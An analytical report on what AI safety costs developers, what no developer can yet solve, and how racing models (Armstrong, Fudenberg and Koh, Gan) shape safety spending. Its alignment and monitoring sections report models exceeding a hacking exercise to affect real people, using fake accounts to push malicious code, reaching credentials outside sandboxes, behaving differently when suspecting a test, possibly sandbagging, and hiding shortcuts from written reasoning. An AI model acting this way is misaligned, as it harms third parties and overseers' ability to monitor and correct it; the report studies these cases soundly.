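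The cost of protecting model weights is the hardest to establish, and it depends mainly on which attackers the developer is trying to stop. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of weight security. It judged that the highest, meant to stop the most capable states, would probably require help from government security agencies. Lower levels require security engineers, as well as restrictions that slow down the developer's own researchers. A team of 100 security engineers at $1 million each per year would cost $100 million a year, and a small company with a valuable model would need nearly as many as a large one.

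### A worked example of the safety tax

The classifier figures allow an estimate of one part of the safety tax for a company of Anthropic's size. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and revenue at $16.28 billion. The estimate assumes that Anthropic applies the classifiers to all its traffic, that the whole serving cost is for computing, and that each wrong refusal loses the average revenue from one request.

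| Cost over six months | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23% of $2.4bn = $552m | 0.8% of $2.4bn = $19m |
| Sales lost to wrong refusals | 0.38% of $16.28bn = $62m | 0.05% of $16.28bn = $8m |
| Total | $614m | $27m |
| Share of revenue | 3.8% | 0.2% |

The extra computing for the first version would have cost about a third of Anthropic's adjusted operating income. A developer that left out such filters in 2025 could have argued with some justification that it couldn't afford them, but that argument would be hard to believe a year later.

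Some of the assumptions make these totals too high. The serving cost may include more than computing, and it already includes the cost of any filters Anthropic was running. Developers also need strict filters only on models that could provide dangerous information. But treating a wrong refusal as one lost request probably understates the cost, because an annoyed customer may leave altogether. If each wrong refusal cost ten times as much, the total for the later version would rise to about $100 million, still only 0.6% of revenue.

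Training a model to behave well can also make it perform worse. 苗 puts the loss from training on human ratings at about 30%, which would be far more than the loss from any filter. No single figure can hold for every task, though. The same training also teaches models to follow instructions, and few customers would want a model that couldn't, so some of the loss comes from making a usable product rather than from safety work.

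### Who has the money

Anthropic can afford much more than filters. Tully puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more than that. Rijo reports purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, spread over about two decades. According to Tully, an earlier version of the prospectus listed contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that amount cannot be cancelled. These commitments make delaying a model more expensive, because Anthropic pays for the machines whether or not the model is on sale, but they don't make a filter unaffordable. Machines are also scarce. In the third quarter the company spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under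 its long contracts. A safety experiment may therefore cost more than the average price of computing suggests.

Safety work also has limits that money doesn't remove. Anthropic told investors that its models could develop so quickly that it would be unable to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

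Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025, including capacity for serving customers. The table shows these estimates beside the developers' scores in the summer 2026 safety index.

| Developer | Computing power, in thousands of H100 chips (90% range) | Safety index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 2.01 |
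| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 2.66 |
| Meta | 996 (606–1,638) | 1.32 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 (551–700) | 0.65 |

The three developers with the most computing power also have the best scores, which fits the idea that safety depends on resources. But Meta's range for computing power overlaps almost completely with Anthropic's, and its score is half of Anthropic's, which suggests that a lack of computing power isn't Meta's main problem.

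xAI has the least computing power of the five, yet at the end of 2025 it had 1.6 times as much as OpenAI had a year earlier. By then OpenAI was already publishing a safety framework and inviting outside testers. xAI's owner, SpaceX, even has computing power to spare. Its own prospectus, as described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, records a contract to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A safety team of 200 people, the size reported for OpenAI's, would cost $200 million a year at $1 million each, which is about five days' rent. xAI would still have to find 200 suitable people, and that would take longer than five days.

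Mistral and DeepSeek are in a different position, and Epoch AI's estimates do not cover them. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a large sum for a European start-up but less than 2% of what Anthropic now holds in cash. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The $600,000 of human testing in the example above would have added more than a tenth to that cost, but it equals about five minutes of Anthropic's revenue. These figures give only a sense of scale, because DeepSeek's total spending was certainly much higher than the cost of one run and both companies have since released newer models.

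For such companies, the split between fixed and variable costs matters more than the total. Filters cost a percentage of the computing that serves customers, so a developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's traffic pays roughly a hundredth as much for them. Research staff and security are largely fixed costs. A modest programme with 50 safety researchers, 50 security engineers and $50 million for computing and tests would cost $150 million a year if each person costs $1 million. That is 0.2% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate, but 30% of sales for a developer that sells $500 million a year. Lower salaries in Paris or Hangzhou would reduce the bill considerably, but the smaller company would still spend a much larger share of its sales on safety.

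### What a poorer developer can copy

Once one developer has worked out how to make a safeguard work, others can often read how it was done. Anthropic, for example, has publicly described the design of its classifiers. A competitor would have to write its own rules about what to block, generate example conversations with a language model, train a small classifier on them and fit a probe to its own model's internal activations. It would need a few good engineers and would have to redo part of the work for each new model, but it could skip the years of failed attempts that came before.

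Some safeguards stop working once a developer publishes its model weights, however much it spent on them.

| Safeguard | What a poorer developer needs | After it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Published methods and some computing | Users can train the refusals away |
| Filters and probes | Published designs and its own training examples | Users can leave them out |
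| Automated tests | Public test sets and a few staff | The results may not hold for versions that others retrain |
| Attack tests by people | Specialists, and several hundred thousand dollars a round | Testing matters more, because the developer can't recall the model |
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | Staff in proportion to its traffic | It sees only the customers who use its own servers |
| Weight security | Large fixed spending | There is nothing left to steal |
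| Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data | Computing to sort the data, and care not to lose useful texts | Much of the benefit remains, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |

Mistral and DeepSeek can put a filter on the services they run. It will stop a careless or lazy user, but a determined one can download the model and run it without the filter. To prevent that, the company would have to stop publishing the weights of its strongest models, which for Mistral would mean giving up a selling point. The cost of an effective filter is therefore mostly commercial, and a bigger engineering budget would not reduce it.

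Other safeguards are cheap enough for any company in the index. A lawyer could draft either a whistleblowing policy or a first version of a safety framework in a few weeks, although the tests the framework requires will cost more. Lack of money therefore probably doesn't explain why four companies have no framework, or why xAI didn't return the institute's survey.

Splitting the six trailing developers by wealth gives a crude estimate that lack of money might explain about a fifth of the poorer group's gap with the leaders. Meta, xAI and Alibaba belong to very large companies and average 0.95 in the index. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are much smaller and average 0.56. The leading three average 2.32, so the poorer group is 1.76 points behind them and the richer group is 1.37 points behind. The 0.39-point difference between the two groups is the part that might be due to money.

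This estimate could easily change because each group has only three companies. Z.ai alone scores higher than xAI and fractionally higher than Alibaba. The groups also differ in other ways, such as how many members publish model weights. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, so Alibaba may have less computing power for safety research than its wealth suggests. The index also hardly measures the areas where money probably matters most, such as weight security and original research. A small developer may lack the means for those, but even the poorest of the nine could do considerably more on filters, basic tests and written policies.

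## Which safety problems can no developer yet solve?

No developer can yet reliably determine exactly how dangerous its newest model is, guarantee how the model will behave, or keep the most capable states from stealing it. Anthropic could pay for filters, testers and security engineers many times over and still be unable to do these things. No company in the AI Safety Index scored above a D+ for its plans to control future systems, which is consistent with even the leading developers lacking solutions.

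### Measuring how dangerous a model is

Most safety frameworks contain if-then rules, which require the developer to add stronger safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These rules only work if the developer can tell whether a model has that capability. When it revised its framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often could not. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the models pose little risk. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, since a model may pass these tests and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work.

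An invented example shows how an easy test becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes the test 99% of the time. While models are weak, harmless ones pass only 20% of the time, so a fail is very reassuring because it lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 0.3%. Later, when harmless models pass 90% of the time, few models fail, and a pass raises the probability from 20% to only 22%.

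More realistic tests are slow, and by the time they finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. A bigger budget would pay for more participants but would not make the experiments much faster.

Tests of software skills have run into a similar problem. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities and said it would need more hard tasks to find one. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including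 scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

Access to a company's internal data may not be enough to determine how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of non-public evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is not much use as a trigger if specialists with that much access can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

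Some of the uncertainty outside the company, though, comes from Anthropic's choice to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the evidence could help other developers move faster. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

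### Protecting the weights from states

RAND described its highest level of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic quoted this when it explained why some safeguards may be beyond any single company.

Hiring more security engineers wouldn't be enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. The weights have to be in the memory of many chips whenever customers use the model, so the developer can't keep them offline. The developer buys its chips, network equipment and much of its software from other companies, and a state could tamper with any of them. A state can also bribe or threaten employees. A private company has no intelligence service to warn it of such operations, and it can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

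RAND published this judgement in 2024, and Anthropic still relied on it in February 2026. The company has since set a goal of starting "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to secure information, which suggests that it doesn't expect to be able to buy a solution. Lower levels of security are still worth paying for, because most attackers are not states making their greatest effort. But anyone who does steal a model can do whatever the user of an open model can.

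### Knowing how a model will behave

Alignment is the work of getting a model to act as its developer intends, even when nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved".

AISI had seen this in its own tests, when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to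 approve malicious code.

Developers can test for such behaviour and train against it, and the results can look very good. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1%. If that fall reflects how the model behaves in ordinary use, Anthropic made a serious problem more than 90% less frequent.

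The difficulty is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In principle, suspicion could account for the entire improvement. Suppose that Mythos 5 never suspected anything, and that Mythos 5.2 suspects a test 96% of the time and then misuses outside files or credentials in only 1.6% of runs. Suppose also that in the other 4% of runs it behaves exactly like Mythos 5. The overall rate is then

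0.96 × 1.6% + 0.04 × 39% = 3.1%

which is the rate that Anthropic measured.

These assumptions are extreme. The 96% comes from AISI's tests, not from the sandbox, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is also evidence against such a bleak reading. Its rate in the sandbox was 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Training therefore probably caused a good part of the fall, but it is hard to say how much because a model may suspect a test without writing so. Anthropic says the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum reported in October that, even before Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they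 knew they were in a test.

A model that knows it is being tested could also distort tests of capability by deliberately doing worse than it could. Google examines this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Misalignment would then make capabilities harder to measure, because a developer needs the model's cooperation to find out what it can do.

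### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. On misalignment, the *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that the company would probably contain the harm from milder forms. Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to be able to limit the harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment. It also lists ways in which it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

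Three METR researchers examined this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

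Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they gave most of the credit to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

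The reason for the verdict matters because limited capability is not a lasting protection. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, one with the skills to cause it, and safeguards that fail. With invented probabilities of 20%, 1% and 50%, the risk is

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.1%

If the next model has a 50% chance of having the skills, and Anthropic's safeguards and quality of training stay the same, the risk rises fifty-fold to 5%. To get back to 0.1%, Anthropic would have to make the product of the other two factors fifty times smaller. But the safeguards might well get worse, since a more skilled model would probably be better at evading them.

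METR's own tests could not establish an upper limit on the skills of Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk assessment. The argument that the models lack dangerous skills therefore depends on trends, the developer's information and judgement about what the models fail to do in practice. That may be enough for now, but each new model will make it harder to rule them out.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. If these ties bias METR, they presumably make it more lenient, which is a reason to doubt its agreement that risk was low, but not its criticisms.

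### When developers make mistakes

Since developers can't guarantee that a model is aligned, they also monitor what it does. They often use other AI systems to read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

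A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Google's Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that was supposed to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed a much larger share.

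Google already had a practice of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, and it cites the episode as an example of why it has that practice. It knew the right method and was willing to use it, and doing so would have required almost no extra resources. The harm came from an error in applying the method. In Kagan and Scholz's terms for factories, this is incompetence, although Google is one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world.

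Anthropic has made errors of the same kind. The headings of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* list several that the company disclosed in August, including exposing its models' reasoning to grading during training and failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage that it had failed to notice.

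Another error let Claude models break into real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents. The company found a fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. Few developers could afford such a search, so money clearly helps with finding mistakes afterwards.

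In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes these incidents and the AISI incident to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better procedures can address the security failure, but nobody yet knows how to remove the two model faults completely.

Mistakes also depend partly on willingness. Checking every training run and test environment takes time, and a developer in a hurry will check less. After its own incident, AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control over internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An institute that sells nothing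 can accept such a delay more easily than a company that loses sales while it waits. The errors at Google and Anthropic may therefore partly reflect how much delay the companies were prepared to accept, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Can a developer always decline to build?

A developer that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still decide not to build it, or to build a less powerful one. On this view, inability is never a complete excuse, because a company that goes ahead without a solution has chosen to take the risk.

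A developer's ability to make a model safe depends on how capable the model is, so the formula at the start should not have treated ability as a fixed number. A developer might be able to reach a safety level of 10 with a modest model but only 8 with its most powerful one. If it builds the powerful one, it falls two points short both because it chose to build that model and because it doesn't know how to make it safer. Developers A and C, neither of which could get beyond 8, could have closed that part of the shortfall by building weaker models, without any new discovery.

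How much a developer avoids by holding back depends on when it stops.

| The developer stops before | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers | Harmful actions by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Letting staff use it | Possible | Avoided | Possible during training and tests |
| Releasing it to customers | Possible | Avoided | Possible in the company's own work too |
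| Publishing the weights | Possible | Possible, though filters help | Possible wherever customers use it |

Declining to release a model is a much weaker safeguard than declining to train it. The incidents with Mythos 5 and the earlier Claude models happened during tests, not customer use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But a developer deciding whether to train a model has no finished model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts, which are even less certain than tests.

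A company can decline to build a model it knows to be dangerous, but it usually has only a suspicion, and stopping at every suspicion would mean giving up many harmless models. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 unit to the company and to society, and that a dangerous model would do 10 units of harm, 2 of which the company would bear. Society gains from the release only if the probability of danger is below 10%, but the company gains as long as it is below 50%. If tests showed a probability of 30%, the company would have to defend a release whose expected harm to society clearly exceeded its benefit. If tests show only that the probability is between 2% and 30%, the company can choose a figure near the bottom and sincerely call the release reasonable. Poor measurement makes it easier for a developer that is unwilling to invest in safety to go ahead, and harder for outsiders to tell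 that it is unwilling.

However, uncertainty doesn't force a developer to go ahead. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, at what it says was a reasonable cost. Giving up a model would cost far more. How well uncertainty excuses a developer also depends on the problem. A developer that has tested a model as well as anyone can and found nothing alarming has a much better excuse than one that trains a model worth stealing, knowing that it can't keep out the most capable states.

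Developers also argue that a refusal by one company would achieve little if its rivals went ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company can do most to raise standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, who had objected, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken, such as strong biological safeguards. According to White, Amodei called on companies in September to "pace the frontier", and in December he proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

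If Amodei means what he says, Anthropic would be willing to slow down, provided a law also held back its rivals. Calvin objects that the company could slow down more than it does without waiting for them. Both can be right, because Anthropic is able to stop on its own, but whether stopping would make the world safer depends on how its competitors would respond.

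## How does competition change what a developer will spend on safety?

Competition can lower a developer's willingness to invest in safety, because any precaution that takes time gives a rival the chance to finish first. Researchers have built simple models of such races to work out how strong this effect is and whether developers can hold one another back. Amodei and Calvin disagree about how competitors would respond if one company slowed down, and each model implies an answer.

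### A race with one winner

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level alone then determines the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.4, the AI has a 40% chance of working as intended and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

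A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader can afford some safety and still win, but if it chooses too much, the runner-up will cut its own safety and overtake. Let s be the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety just below s minus the lead, which makes winning worth about s − lead to it. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The leader reaches its limit when the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

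s − lead = s × (1 − enmity)

s = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by conceding, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and both options are worth nothing to the runner-up. The probability of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, although neither team's ability has changed. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, lead divided by enmity, with safety capped at 1 when the lead exceeds the enmity.

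Additional teams make a large lead less likely. If capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the report's formula for the average probability of disaster gives 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

The model also implies that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its safety almost to nothing to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its rival's capability gains only a small chance of winning from each cut.

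Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the assumption that even the slightest advantage guarantees winning the race. When luck also plays a part, public information is often safer than private information, because teams compete less when they discover that one is far ahead. In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's AI, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, partly because each team then relies on the other's precautions.

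### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

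When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that winning with a safe AGI is worth 10 to a firm, that a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and that the probability of catastrophe is 60%. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −6. A firm that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −5.2, which is slightly better. Joining is still better if the additional competitor raises the probability of catastrophe to 65%, since the firm then expects −5.8.

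This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. It also gives a self-interested company a reason to support a common rule, which would bind its rivals and so reduce the pressure to keep up with them, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe only when the number of competitors is below the critical number, because firms then put enough of the additional resources into safety. Above that number, additional resources raise the risk. A poorer developer might therefore use cheaper computing or additional engineers for safety in one market and for speed in another, even with the same ability and preferences.

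### When two developers can hold back together

Developers can also watch one another and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions steadily raise the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within this threshold. Once that firm crosses it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

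Let g be the speed at which the threshold advances. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Racing is 1 − g faster than pacing. If only one firm races, it gains (1 − g)α. If both race, each gains only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress reduces its profit. The firms' choices depend on how these gains compare with a particular average of the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) over a race that starts at the threshold.

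| Hazard | Possible outcomes for two level firms at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting joint pacing breaks down |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; unconditional racing breaks down |

The firms therefore find it easier to cooperate when the hazard is large. When it is small, each firm gains more from racing than it loses through the additional risk, so no firm can credibly promise to pace. Patience also makes cooperation easier, because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on. Faster safety progress favours pacing too, because a firm then gains less by outrunning that progress.

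In the middle range, the firms are like Developer C, which will reach a high level of safety only if its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. On their scale, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it holds back while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. So it races, even though both firms would be better off if both paced.

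The leading firm can end the race by slowing down first, if its rival is prepared to slow down too once it has caught up. The leader will do this only if safety is not too far behind capabilities. Otherwise it prefers to keep racing, because while waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to danger from the capabilities it already had.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can race in secret if its rival sees only released models. If g is 0.5 and the firm releases models six months after building them, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the example above, with a constant hazard, a firm that broke the agreement would get 0.34 if its rival responded at once and about 0.42 if the rival never found out. It would get 0.40 from pacing, so the agreement holds only if discovery comes soon enough. The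 delay matters only at intermediate hazards, because pacing holds despite any delay when the hazard is high enough and fails even with immediate discovery when it is low enough.

Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' because the two models differ in how often developers choose a safety level. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can reward a rival's restraint and respond to a breach. Frontier developers release models every few months and can change course between releases, so repeated choice is the more realistic assumption unless one of them expects a single breakthrough to settle the race.

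### From 18 months to 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of such a race, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

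If the three developers race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6%. It would nearly halt capability research, which would receive only 0.06% of their computing power.

Developers go faster when racing than under the common rule for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any developer would destroy the future profits of all three, but each developer counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when deciding how fast to go. The second is that the developer that arrives earliest is most likely to win a commercial prize. A 12-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, but when all three speed up together, their chances of winning don't change.

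A developer's choice comes down to whether one more month of delay removes enough danger. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of its payoff because it values early profits more than late ones, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize improves. As the developer counts only a third of the danger, it will accept a month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

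Under the common rule, the developers count the whole hazard and ignore the competition between them, so they accept the delay if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%, one thirty-third of the reduction they would need without the rule.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
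| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each developer is first made to count all the hazard its own research adds, the probability of catastrophe drops to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

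Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then set competition just strong enough to make that their best choice. The 69 months follow from these inputs and the assumption that a year of safety research removes 64% of the hazard at every later stage. If safety research removed none of the hazard, delay would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

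The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because other inputs give smaller effects. If racing carried a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the probability of catastrophe from racing were below about 12%, or the race took less than about 13 months, even the strongest contest could not explain the assumed racing speed.

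Racing developers also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. In Gan's calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but because developers speed up, it falls only to 66%. Requiring each developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, rather than 5%, would still leave a racing industry with a 54% probability of catastrophe.

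If every developer published its capability findings immediately, the contest could end without a speed limit. No developer could then get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice developers publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### If one developer slows down alone

The models give conflicting answers about what happens when a single company holds back.

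| Model | Response to one developer's restraint |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None while the leader stays within the limit its lead allows; beyond that, a rival overtakes it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down too, if the commitment is credible |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A rival prepared to pace catches up and then paces; a rival committed to racing keeps going |
| Gan | Rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power |

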